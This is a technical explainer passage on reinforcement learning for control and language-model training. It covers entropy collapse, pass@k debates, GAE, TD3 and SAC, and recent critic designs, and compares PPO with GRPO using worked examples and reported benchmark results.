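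The entropy bonus did worst on variety. It made entropy grow uncontrollably after about 400 steps, and the model solved 50.1% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 59.8% for plain GRPO.

Xu and colleagues' method strengthens the updates that raise entropy and weakens those that lower it until the two roughly cancel. It had the highest averages, 52.4% and 51.9%. But they reported each method's checkpoint with the highest average on the test benchmarks, which inflates all the scores and can hide a failure late in training.

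In Yu's experiments, Clip-Cov had the best average of the six methods on the 3-billion-parameter model, but on the larger model its MATH500 accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. The answers ran up to the length limit, and almost none contained a final result in the required format. KL-Cov was best on the larger model but worse than plain GRPO on the smaller one. *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account, reports that Clip-Cov slowed some collapses without preventing them, and that low entropy sometimes accompanied useful learning.

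Jin and colleagues found that reducing the lower limit of the clipping range from 0.8 to 0.72 made the collapse in randomness worse, because unlikely tokens in wrong answers could lose more probability per batch. Raising the limit to 0.88 helped. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found the same pattern and concluded that suitable clipping can prevent collapse without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty.

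Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, report that models trained with their entropy-preserving methods performed better and remained easier to train on new tasks. Final scores may not capture this second benefit.

### Behaviour that training never samples

A sampled policy gradient contains terms only for the actions the agent took, so no update directly rewards or penalizes a behaviour that never appears in the samples. Cui's main runs collected 4,096 answers per batch, eight for each of 512 prompts. A behaviour that occurs in one answer in ten million would appear about once in 2,400 batches. If its probability stayed the same, it would appear about 100 times in a billion answers after training.

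Training can indirectly change the probability of a behaviour that the model never tries. Rewarding one answer makes others less likely, and shared parameters spread each update to similar situations. But a developer can't rely on these side effects to remove an unwanted behaviour, and high training rewards are not evidence that it is gone. Training also can't directly reward a desirable behaviour, such as a careful strategy, if the model never tries it.

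Entropy collapse makes this worse because the model samples fewer and fewer alternatives. Sampling with more randomness can help if a behaviour is merely rare, but if it depends on a condition that no training prompt contains, the developer has to create that condition first. The developer can also insert examples written by people or other models, but the model being trained didn't produce them, so they bring the difficulties of off-policy data.

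### New abilities or sharper old ones

If training can only reinforce what a model already does, it may make existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and the other never. Its average pass@1 has risen from 10% to 45%, but its average pass@64 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

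In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found that RLVR improved accuracy when models had few attempts at a problem, but that with many attempts the base models could solve more problems than the trained ones. They concluded that the training mostly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce.

Yu's 2026 results for the 7-billion-parameter model support the same conclusion. Training raised single-answer accuracy on MATH500 from 36.0% to between 68.6% and 77.2%. But the base model's pass@64 was already 94.8%, and none of the five methods with a usable result exceeded it. Every method also reduced the variety of correct solution strategies. On the smaller model, four of the six methods exceeded the base model's 92.8%, by at most 0.8 points. Because the base model already scores about 95%, MATH500 leaves little room to detect new abilities.

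By contrast, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. Their ProRL study reports that the trained model solved some tasks that the base model failed however many attempts it had. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, also claim gains at extremely large values of k. Cui and colleagues accept that performance reaches a ceiling when entropy runs out, but they attribute the ceiling to the narrow output distributions of language models rather than to reinforcement learning.

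These results can all be true, since short runs on one kind of problem may sharpen a model's existing abilities while longer and more varied training adds new ones. Pass@k can't fully settle whether an ability is new. A base model may guess the right number, which makes it seem to have already had an ability that the trained model gained. Conversely, a solution that the base model would produce once in a billion attempts counts as new in any feasible test. For a developer who will sample only a few answers, raising the chance of a solution from one in a billion to one in two does amount to a new ability in practice.

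## Training an actor and a critic together

An actor-critic agent replaces some or all of the noisy sampled return in REINFORCE with its critic's estimates. This reduces the noise, but the critic's mistakes then affect the actor, and every change in the actor changes the values the critic should predict.

### One training cycle

Advantage actor-critic (A2C) has a critic that estimates state values. It repeats four steps:

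1. The actor plays for a while with its current policy.
2. The learner estimates the advantage of each action the actor took. The simplest estimate is the one-step advantage, δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), with V = 0 once the episode has ended. This is the TD error for state values.
3. The learner updates the actor along ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ), multiplied by the estimated advantage.
4. The learner fits the critic to the new data, discards the data and starts again.

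Suppose the agent in the two-step task chooses "go" half the time in A and "right" 20% of the time in B, and the critic has the correct values, 0.77 for A and 0.6 for B. In 100 episodes, the agent reaches B about 50 times and earns the reward of 3 about 10 times. The one-step advantages, including +2.4 for "right" and −0.23 for "go", equal the true ones worked out in earlier sections.

Suppose the update raises "right" to 30% and lowers "go" to 44%. The true value of B rises to 0.9 and that of A to 0.92, so the critic is out of date. In the next 100 episodes, the agent reaches B only about 44 times, which leaves less data for correcting V(B).

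The order of the last two steps matters. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) update the actor before the critic. If the learner first fitted the critic perfectly to a single episode of "go" and "right", V(B) would be 3 and V(A) would be 2.7, so both advantages would be zero and the actor would learn nothing from its success. The researchers also limit how far each update can move the critic's predictions, so that the critic doesn't overfit to the latest batch.

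### Trading critic error against sampling noise

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the TD errors that follow an action, with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, only the one-step advantage is left. With λ = 1, the critic's estimates for all later states cancel, and the sum becomes Gₜ − V(sₜ), the full return minus a baseline.

Suppose the critic estimates V(B) as 2 when the true value is 0.6, while V(A) is still correct. The one-step advantage of "go" is then 0.9 × 2 − 0.77 = +1.03 instead of −0.23, so the update has the wrong sign. A higher λ gives more weight to the next TD error, which is 3 − 2 = +1 after "right" and 0 − 2 = −2 after "left". This error averages −1.4, so weighting it more moves the advantage estimate back towards the true value on average.

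| λ | Average advantage of "go", V(B) = 2 | Average advantage of "go", V(B) = 0.6 (correct) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.03 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.40 | −0.23 | 0.54 |
| 0.95 | −0.17 | −0.23 | 1.03 |
| 1 | −0.23 | −0.23 | 1.08 |

With λ = 0, a correct critic gives the right answer without noise, but if the critic is wrong, a low λ gives the wrong answer every time, and collecting more data with the same critic doesn't help. The advantage of "stop" is +0.23 at every λ, so the average update favours "go" whenever λ is below about 0.63. An error in V(A) wouldn't have this effect, because it shifts the advantages of "go" and "stop" equally.

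In longer tasks, λ also affects how far ahead TD errors influence the estimate. Those more than about 1/(1 − γλ) steps away have little weight. With γ = 0.99, that is 100 steps for λ = 1 and about 20 for λ = 0.96.

Schulman and colleagues tested different values of λ on simulated control tasks. In 21 runs of a pole-balancing task, values between 0.92 and 0.98 gave the fastest improvement. For a two-legged walking robot, the best range over nine runs was 0.96 to 0.99. A four-legged robot also learned best with 0.96. When the two-legged robot had to stand up from the floor, 0.96 and 1 did about equally well. The one-step advantage performed poorly because it introduced too much bias. These ranges are useful starting points, but the best λ depends on how accurate the critic is, which varies between tasks and during training.

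### When a wrong critic helps

The false advantage of +1.03 is harmful if the agent can't improve in B. Suppose the reward of 3 comes at random in 20% of visits, whatever the agent does. "Go" is then always worth 0.54, and raising its probability from 50% to 90% lowers the expected return from 0.77 to 0.59. The extra visits to B eventually bring V(B) down to 0.6, and the actor can return to "stop" if it still tries that action often enough.

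In the original task, the same error helps. The correct gradient leads the agent away from B before it has learned to go right at B. The inflated value sends the agent to B more often, so it gets more practice there, and the true value of B rises towards 3. This is luck, because the inflated value was not based on any evidence that the agent would improve.

Value estimates that are too low can be harder to correct. Suppose the agent has learned to go right 90% of the time, so B is worth 2.7 and "go" is worth 2.43. If the critic still estimates V(B) at 0.6, the one-step advantage is higher for "stop", and the agent visits B less often. The critic then gets less of the data it needs to correct its estimate.

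### Actors that climb the critic's surface

In A2C and PPO, the critic only scales the updates for actions the actor has sampled, though PPO also clips the importance ratio. With λ = 1 in generalized advantage estimation, even a bad critic adds noise to these updates but no bias.

DDPG, TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) and SAC (soft actor-critic) use the critic differently. Their critics learn action values Q(s, a) from a replay buffer, and the actor changes its action in whatever direction raises Q. For DDPG's single action π(s), the chain rule gives the actor's gradient:

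∇J = E[∇ₐQ(s, a) · ∇π(s)], with ∇ₐQ evaluated at a = π(s)

The first factor is the direction in which a small change of action would increase the critic's estimate, and the second is how the actor's parameters affect the action. The learner can apply this rule to old states from the buffer, so it needs less fresh data than A2C or PPO. However, it has no full sampled return to compensate for an error in Q.

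The actor also uses the slope of Q, which the critic's training targets don't directly specify. Suppose the true value of an action a in some state is 1 − a², so the best action is 0. The critic has learned 1 − a² + 0.5a, which is exactly right at a = 0 but has the wrong slope there. The actor moves to a = 0.25, where the critic's estimate is 1.06 and the true value is 0.94. If the slope error had the opposite sign, the actor would move to −0.25, where both values would be the same as before. Errors that cancel on average therefore still lead to overestimation, because the actor moves toward actions whose values the critic overestimates. The maximum in Q-learning has the same effect.

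*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proves that small actor updates can lead the critic to overestimate the resulting policy. The proof compares a policy updated using the learned critic with one updated by the same amount using the true action values. The critic scores the first policy higher, but the second has the higher true value. If the critic doesn't underestimate the second policy on average, its average estimate for the first must be equal to or above the true value.

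"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" tested whether the critic overestimates in practice by training DDPG on two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker2d. It compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return from 1,000 episodes that started from states in the replay buffer. The critic clearly overestimated on both robots. A version of Double DQN's correction barely helped, because the actor changes slowly, which kept the current and target networks too similar.

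Schulman and colleagues had already preferred a state-value critic because V(s) has fewer inputs than Q(s, a) and is easier to learn, and because raising λ in GAE can reduce the influence of the critic's errors. They also acknowledged that methods like DDPG could work with suitable tuning, at least on smaller problems than theirs.

### Twin critics, delayed updates and smoothing

TD3 is Fujimoto and colleagues' modification of DDPG. *HypEMBER* (2026), a paper on learning to control dynamical systems, still introduces TD3 as a way to keep critic errors from spreading to the policy. TD3 makes three changes:

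- **Twin critics.** The learner trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates in the target for both. If they rate the next action at 2.4 and 1.8, the target uses 1.8. When both are correct on average but have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of σ, the lower one is 0.56σ too low on average, so the target penalizes uncertain estimates.
- **Delayed actor updates.** The actor and the target networks update only once for every two critic updates, which gives the critics time to reduce their errors before the actor moves again.
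- **Target smoothing.** The learner adds a small random amount to the next action before the critics evaluate it. A false peak in Q that covers only a narrow range of actions then has less influence on the target.

The full target is

y = r + γ · min over i = 1, 2 of Qᵢ(s′, π(s′) + noise), computed with target networks

Fujimoto and colleagues tested each change by removing it from TD3. The table gives the average return at the end of ten training runs of a million steps each. "Retuned DDPG" uses TD3's network design, settings and exploration noise but none of its three changes.

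| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Retuned DDPG with twin critics | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without twin critics | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| TD3 without delayed updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| TD3 without smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |

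Twin critics matter most. Removing them reduces the return by 80% on Ant and by over 40% on Hopper and Walker2d, but slightly increases it on HalfCheetah. On Ant, they account for nearly all of the improvement over retuned DDPG.

The evidence for delayed updates is weaker. They clearly help on Hopper, but on HalfCheetah and Walker2d the version without them scored slightly higher. The difference of about 430 on Ant could be chance. In a separate comparison of the runs' best scores, TD3 had a standard deviation of about 1,000 on Ant, which gives a standard error of roughly 320 for ten runs. Delaying the actor's updates does save computation, because it halves their number.

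Settings can matter as much as algorithms. A standard implementation of DDPG scored 3,163 on HalfCheetah, against 8,401 for the retuned one.

Fujimoto and colleagues argue that the underestimation caused by twin critics is far less harmful than overestimation, because the actor avoids underrated actions and so doesn't spread their errors. This is plausible, and their results on these robots support it. But an actor that avoids an underrated action also doesn't collect the data that would correct the estimate, as with V(B) above.

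### An actor that stays random

SAC adds an entropy bonus to the reward at every step, so the agent maximizes

J = E[Σ (rₜ + τ · H(π(· | sₜ)))]

where the temperature τ sets how much randomness is worth. Unlike an ordinary entropy bonus, this one also counts the randomness of later steps, so the critic gives higher values to states from which the agent can continue to act randomly:

V(s) = E[Q(s, a) − τ log π(a | s)]

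The ideal policy for a given critic is the one used in Boltzmann exploration, which chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ). In state B, where the values are 3 and 0, it chooses "right" 73% of the time for τ = 3, 95% for τ = 1 and practically 100% for τ = 0.2. With continuous actions, SAC usually can't compute this distribution exactly, so its actor outputs a normal distribution and is trained to bring it as close to the ideal as possible. The actor still follows the slope of Q, but averages it over a range of actions instead of using the slope at a single action. SAC also uses the lower of two critics' estimates.

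*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) compared SAC with a deterministic variant on a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions. Over five runs of each, SAC learned much more consistently than the variant. Both had two critics, so the number of critics can't explain the difference. The variant removed the random policy and the entropy bonus and used fixed exploration noise, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. The paper also reports that SAC could learn the humanoid task with a single critic, though two made training considerably faster, especially on harder tasks.

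SAC is sensitive to the scale of the rewards, since multiplying them all by ten has the same effect as dividing τ by ten. On Ant, when the rewards were too small, the policy became nearly uniform and failed to learn well. When they were too large, the policy learned quickly at first but then became nearly deterministic and settled on poor behaviour. Haarnoja and colleagues had to tune the scale for each task. Later versions of SAC adjust τ automatically during training.

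It is unclear from these two papers whether TD3 or SAC is better. Fujimoto and colleagues report scores of 4,372 for TD3 and 655 for SAC on Ant, while Haarnoja and colleagues report that SAC beat the other methods, including TD3, by a large margin on harder tasks. Each team ran the other's published code. SAC's need for a suitable reward scale might explain part of the disagreement.

### Failures that come from training both networks

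An actor can change faster than its critic can learn to evaluate it. Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on Hopper by training critics for a fixed policy and for a policy that kept learning from its critic. In both cases, they varied how quickly the target network followed the current one. With a fixed policy, the value estimates converged at every speed, although they were more volatile without a target network. With a learning policy, the estimates diverged when the target network changed quickly.

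This experiment shows that critic training alone doesn't explain the divergence. A poor critic leads to a poor actor update, and the new actor then relies on actions whose values the critic has hardly learned. Slow target networks interrupt this loop. Delaying the actor's updates should help for the same reason, but judging by the table above, it adds little on most of these robots once the target networks are slow.

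A second problem arises when the actor and the critic share layers. A2C implementations for Atari games often use one network with two outputs and minimize

policy loss + c · value loss

The value loss is a squared error, so if the critic's estimate is off by 50 and the loss's weight c is 0.5, the gradient at the value output is 25. With advantages rescaled to about 1, the gradient at the policy outputs is at most about 1. The shared layers may then change mostly to reduce the value loss, and these changes can alter the policy in ways unrelated to the advantages.

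In the Atari experiments in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017), the actor and critic shared the convolutional layers and the first fully connected layer. A weight of c = 0.5 on the critic's loss worked well across many environments, while c = 100 made learning unstable. Sharing may not have caused the instability, because the larger weight also makes the critic's own updates 200 times as strong before any rescaling by the optimizer. Repeating the comparison with separate networks would test this.

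DDPG-style actors can also get stuck even when the critic is right. Suppose an action is worth 1 if it exceeds 0.9 and 0 otherwise, and the actor currently outputs −0.5. Exploration noise sometimes produces an action above 0.9, so the buffer contains rewarded examples and the critic learns them correctly. But the slope of Q at −0.5 is zero, so the actor's output doesn't change. A Q-learning agent that chose from a list of possible actions would pick one above 0.9 immediately. If Q also had a small peak at −0.5, the slope around it would keep returning the actor there, despite the much better actions above 0.9.

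*The problem with DDPG* (2019) used a very simple benchmark to study a related deadlock in deterministic tasks with sparse rewards. It found that an actor-critic learner can get stuck even when exploration consistently finds the reward. If the reward is found too late in training, the actor and critic may already have settled into a state where rewarded samples have no effect. The benchmark ruled out other explanations, such as poor exploration, overestimation and the deadly triad. How often this deadlock occurs in more complex tasks remained open.

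A random actor can escape a flat region if its actions are spread widely enough. In the example above, a normal distribution centred on −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.7 produces an action above 0.9 in 2.3% of samples, so the average slope is no longer zero. With a standard deviation of 0.1, such actions practically never occur.

The reward-scale experiment with SAC on Ant is the closest test of whether actors get stuck at poor peaks in the critic's Q surface. Haarnoja and colleagues attribute the poor results of nearly deterministic policies to a lack of exploration. But the learning curves can't show whether the actor was stuck at a small peak of an otherwise accurate Q surface or the critic had never been trained on better actions.

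### Checking a critic

As with an action-value agent, a developer can detect overestimation by comparing the critic's estimates with actual returns. For SAC, those returns must include the entropy bonus. A gap between the twin critics' estimates is a warning sign that is easier to check, but because both critics learn from the same targets, their estimates can match and still be wrong.

For A2C and PPO, developers usually monitor the explained variance:

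1 − Var(return − V) / Var(return)

An explained variance of 1 means the critic predicts returns perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than a constant. A low value doesn't always mean the critic is bad. In state B, the returns are 3 or 0 depending on which action the agent samples, so even a perfect V(B) has an explained variance of 0 there.

High explained variance doesn't guarantee good updates either, because adding a constant to every estimate leaves it unchanged. Suppose V(A) and V(B) are both 1.4 too high, at 2.17 and 2. The one-step advantages in A are then −0.37 for "go" and −1.17 for "stop", so the average update favours "go", which is the worse action under the current policy. The average difference between returns and estimates would reveal this error.

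These checks don't test the critic's slope, which DDPG, TD3 and SAC actors follow. In the earlier example, the critic's value was exactly right at a = 0, yet the actor moved in the wrong direction. With a simulator, a developer can test the slope by changing the action slightly in both directions, running the policy from there and comparing the returns. The developer should also track the size of the actor's gradient and, for random policies, the entropy. A gradient near zero can mean the actor has found the best action or is stuck on a plateau.

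### When Q-learning and policy gradients coincide

Q-learning and a policy-gradient method with a critic can make the same update on average. Schulman and colleagues proved this for tasks that penalize the agent for deviating from a reference policy π₀. If π₀ is uniform, this penalty is the same as an entropy bonus, apart from a constant.

Soft Q-learning replaces the maximum in Q-learning with a smooth version, V(s) = τ log E[exp(Q(s, a)/τ)], where the average is over actions from π₀. The agent then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to π₀(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/τ). The policy and the state value therefore both come from the same Q, and rearranging gives

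Q(s, a) = V(s) + τ log(π(a | s) / π₀(a | s))

Substituting this into the squared-error loss of Q-learning splits the loss gradient into two parts. One is τ times the gradient of a policy-gradient loss, and the other fits V(s) to the observed returns.

State B shows the split in numbers. Suppose τ = 1, the reference policy is uniform, and both estimates start at 0, so the agent chooses each action half the time. Before multiplication by the learning rate, the average updates are:

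| | Q(B, right) | Q(B, left) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-gradient part | +0.75 | −0.75 |
| Value-fitting part | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| Total, equal to the soft Q-learning update | +1.50 | 0 |

Only the first part changes the action probabilities, because the second raises both estimates equally. This may help explain why Q-learning can produce good policies even when its value estimates are inaccurate.

For the equality to hold, the agent must compute its policy directly from Q and collect its data with that policy. The returns must include the penalty at later steps, and the learner must weight the value error by 1/τ relative to the policy-gradient part. Even then, the equality holds only on average, so individual sampled updates can differ. *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q* (2017) gives a shorter argument for a weaker result, that both methods reach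 the same solution in expectation if trained to the optimum. Ordinary Q-learning is the limit as τ goes to zero.

Schulman and colleagues also compared the two update rules on Atari games. With their usual τ of 0.01, the theory requires a value weight of 100, which made learning unstable, so they rescaled the two parts of the Q-learning gradient separately to match A2C's weight of 0.5. The two learning curves, each averaged over three runs, were then almost identical in most games. The Q-learning version needed neither a target network nor ε-greedy exploration.

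The match depended on making the two algorithms almost identical except for the form of the update. Standard DQN trains on old data from a replay buffer, takes a hard maximum over actions and explores with ε-greedy actions. This exposes it to the deadly triad, which A2C avoids by training only on fresh data. DDPG, TD3 and SAC break a different condition, because their actor is a separate network that only approximates the best policy for the current Q. The actor can therefore change faster than the critic can keep up, or get stuck where Q is flat, whereas a soft Q-learner's policy changes as soon as its Q does.

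## Whether language-model training needs a critic

A critic for a language model is usually another large network, often a copy of the model that outputs a single value instead of token probabilities. De Oliveira and colleagues note that PPO can require four models in memory: the policy, the critic, a frozen reference policy and a reward model. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that dropping the critic lets a method called ReMax use half as much memory as PPO and train twice as fast, and that ReMax performs equally well.

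Because a language model's reward often comes only at the end of an answer, GRPO can also replace the critic with a simple baseline, the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. The drawback is that every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The learner must also generate several answers per prompt and, as *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, wait for the slowest one before it can update.

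DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with GRPO, which has no critic. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers then largely abandoned critics because of their memory use, complexity and unreliable estimates. Several teams have since tried to make the estimates more reliable.

### Repairing the critic for long answers

Two repairs date from 2025. Yufeng Yuan and colleagues' VC-PPO pretrains the critic, so that the policy doesn't start by learning from uninformative values. It also uses separate values of λ, the setting that mixes bootstrapped and full returns, for the actor and the critic. VAPO, by Yu Yue and colleagues, adjusts λ to the length of the answer. With a fixed λ of 0.99, the TD error that contains the final reward has a weight of 37% in the first token's advantage if the answer is 100 tokens long, but only 0.004% if it is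 1,000 tokens long. The rest of that advantage comes from the critic's own estimates. VAPO's rule for an answer of L tokens is

λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

For long answers, this keeps the weight near exp(−1/α), which is 8% for α = 0.4.

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, combined these ideas with several others in a method called BPCO. They developed it on 1,460 maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve. A sound method should reach nearly 100% reward on such a set, so a failure points to a fault in the training. They changed one component at a time:

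1. PPO's clipping limits the ratio between new and old probabilities, so rare tokens can gain very little per batch. BPCO limits the absolute change in probability instead. With λ = 1, training collapsed under PPO's clipping but was stable under the new limit. With λ = 0.99 it became unstable again, and the researchers kept that setting as a stress test for the next changes.
2. Rewards were 0 or 1, so the true values had to lie between them, but the critic's estimates often didn't. BPCO converts the critic's raw output z to V = 1/2 + arctan(z)/π. An output of 1 becomes 0.75, and an output of 10 becomes 0.97. This change let the training reward approach 1.
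3. The critic trains on the final reward instead of a target that contains its own earlier estimates. With the bootstrapped target, its explained variance rose to nearly 1 while the policy remained unstable, because the critic was partly predicting itself.
4. BPCO doesn't rescale the advantages in each batch. Near the end of training, they might have a standard deviation of 0.01, and dividing by that would multiply them by 100, noise included.
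5. The actor uses VAPO's rule with α = 0.4. A fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems outside the training data, soon declined. With λ = 1 there was no such decline, but training was slower.

The critic can also receive the reference answer, since the critic isn't needed after training. On the small set, this sped up learning but made accuracy on AIME 2025 peak earlier. On a larger set of 40,300 problems, it improved training speed and AIME accuracy.

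Qi and colleagues then compared BPCO with a critic that already used Monte Carlo targets and length-adaptive λ, so the two differed only in BPCO's bounded values and unscaled advantages. BPCO did better on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and on two versions of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters. On one of the larger models, AIME accuracy stopped improving after 100 steps with the older critic. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the bound from BPCO slowed learning and lowered AIME accuracy, while rescaling the advantages again did only modest harm.

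BPCO also matched or beat Dr. GRPO, even though Dr. GRPO generated 16 answers per prompt and BPCO generated only one. Among the larger models, BPCO did better on Qwen3-30B-A3B and about equally well on its base version. On open-ended prompts, where another model graded the answers against a rubric, BPCO learned faster, but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up.

Both methods used the same total number of answers, so BPCO saw 16 times as many prompts per update. Some of its lead could come from this variety rather than from the critic. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that one answer per prompt can also work without a critic. It subtracts the average reward of the whole batch, and reports stable training for 6,000 updates on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,450 on a 30-billion-parameter one. This baseline does not account for how hard each prompt is, which adds noise but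 practically no bias. For example, if the batch average is 0.5, a correct answer gets an advantage of +0.5 even on a prompt the model solves 90% of the time, where a perfect critic would give +0.1 at the start of the answer. Comparing this method directly with BPCO would show how much the critic contributes.

### Critics that miss changes within an answer

A critic can predict well which answers will succeed but still be poor at locating where an answer goes right or wrong. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this problem "value flattening" in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*. They took 64 answers by Qwen3-4B-Base to maths problems and cut each one off at 19 different points. The model generated 128 to 256 continuations from each point, and the researchers used the share of correct ones to estimate the true value there.

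The true values often changed sharply between neighbouring points, but the critic's estimates barely changed and sometimes changed in the opposite direction. During training, the critic got better at separating correct answers from wrong ones, but its estimates varied less within each answer. In FrozenLake, a small maze game, the critic's estimates also became smoother and less accurate as the maze grew.

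Li and colleagues trained with λ = 1, so the advantage at each token was the final reward minus the critic's estimate. If that estimate is nearly constant, every token gets nearly the same advantage. PPO then assigns credit much as GRPO does, but needs extra computation to train the critic.

They propose two causes. The first follows from the critic's loss. Every token in an answer has the same target, the final reward R, so the average squared error splits into two parts:

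average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (vₜ − v̄)²

Here vₜ is the estimate at token t and v̄ is the average estimate over the answer. The second part penalizes any variation within the answer. Suppose an answer is correct and the critic estimates 0.2 in the first half and 0.8 in the second. The error is 0.34, while a constant estimate of 0.5 would give 0.25.

This can't be the whole explanation. Over many answers, the expected error of each estimate is still lowest at the true value, so flat estimates aren't optimal for a critic that can represent the true values. The penalty could matter if the critic has seen too little data or can't represent sharp changes. The second proposed cause is that neighbouring tokens share almost all their preceding text, so they produce similar gradients, which move their estimates in the same direction.

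The fix, SP³O, trains the critic at only three points in each answer (30%, 60% and 90% of the way through), plus a fourth at 95% for long answers. The critic still estimates a value at every token. Its squared error within answers fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three points. The table gives average percentage accuracy on seven maths benchmarks and six general reasoning benchmarks.

| Method | 4B model, maths | 4B model, general | 8B model, maths | 8B model, general |
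|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 37.6 | 52.0 | 48.5 | 64.4 |
| GRPO | 39.3 | 56.4 | 47.9 | 64.9 |
| SP³O | 45.6 | 59.3 | 50.5 | 66.4 |

The gains are large on the smaller model and modest on the larger one. The ablations are better evidence for the repair than for the explanation of why it works. Using three to eight points worked well, while 16 or 64 did little better than training on every token. But three randomly placed points gave a maths accuracy of 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO. Random points are also few and usually far apart, so they should have helped if either proposed cause were right. Covering the end of the answer seems to matter too, since adding the 95% point raised accuracy from 44.1% to 45.6% and greatly reduced repetition.

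More accurate critics don't always produce better policies. In maths training by Wei and colleagues, a critic given the reference answer and a solution explained 97% of the variance in reward at the last token, compared with 53% for one without them, but the resulting policies were about equally accurate. No decisions are left to improve by the last token, so a critic's accuracy there is of little use. In Qi's rubric experiment, giving the critic the rubric also improved its predictions without improving the policy.

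### When a critic is worth its cost

Wei and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. PPO and GRPO usually differ in more than the critic, so the researchers gave both the same actor objective, which left advantage estimation as the main difference. The shared objective multiplies each token's advantage by its importance ratio and drops the token if the ratio is below 0.5 or above 5.

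They describe each method's gradient estimate with two numbers. The alignment c is the cosine similarity between its average and the true gradient. The noise scale ν is its variance relative to the squared length of its average. With B episodes or answers per update, the expected cosine similarity to the true gradient is roughly

c / √(1 + ν/B)

Suppose PPO with a bootstrapping critic has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 answers per update, PPO's similarity is 0.57 and GRPO's is 0.30. The two are equal at 1,500 answers, and at 10,000 PPO's is 0.80 and GRPO's is 0.95. GRPO overtakes PPO because larger batches reduce noise but not the critic's bias.

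The experiments covered simulated control, maths problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, and terminal tasks in which a 4-billion-parameter agent ran commands for up to 64 turns. PPO used VAPO's rule for λ, which gave the full return almost no weight at the first step when α = 0.1, 14% of the weight when α = 0.5 and 51% when α = 1.5. The table gives average percentage scores on the test benchmarks.

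| Task and answers per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Maths, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Maths, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Maths, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Maths, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
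| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO does better than GRPO with small batches, but GRPO catches up as batches grow. It clearly overtakes only the PPO version that bootstraps heavily. This helps explain why earlier studies favoured critics, since VAPO used batches of only 512 and the single-rollout method mentioned above used 128.

The control tasks isolate the effect of episode length. On Pendulum, the batch size at which GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO rose from 4 with 5-step episodes to 256 with 25 steps and 65,536 with 200 steps. On HalfCheetah with 200 steps, both lightly bootstrapped versions of PPO still outperformed GRPO at a batch size of 65,536. GRPO's measured noise scale on HalfCheetah rose from 144 with 5 steps to 4,032 with 200.

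In these control tasks, PPO with λ = 1 scored almost exactly the same as PPO with α = 1.5. With λ = 1 the critic is only a baseline, so the critic helped in these tasks by giving each state its own baseline, not by bootstrapping.

Critics saved computation when the budget was small. In the terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 and 128 answers per update slightly outscored GRPO with 512, and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours to GRPO's 342. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours for pretraining the critic, which several runs shared. A developer who trained only once would need about 141 GPU-hours, less than half of GRPO's total. With 2,048 answers per update, GRPO matched PPO while using 18–29% less computation.

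The terminal results are less certain than the others. Each setting had only one training run, and the critic had access to the hidden grading tests. GRPO also used 16 answers per task, so a batch of 128 answers covered 8 tasks for GRPO and 128 for PPO. But Wei's PPO rescaled its advantages in every batch, which Qi and colleagues advise against, so PPO with a better critic recipe might stay ahead at larger batch sizes.

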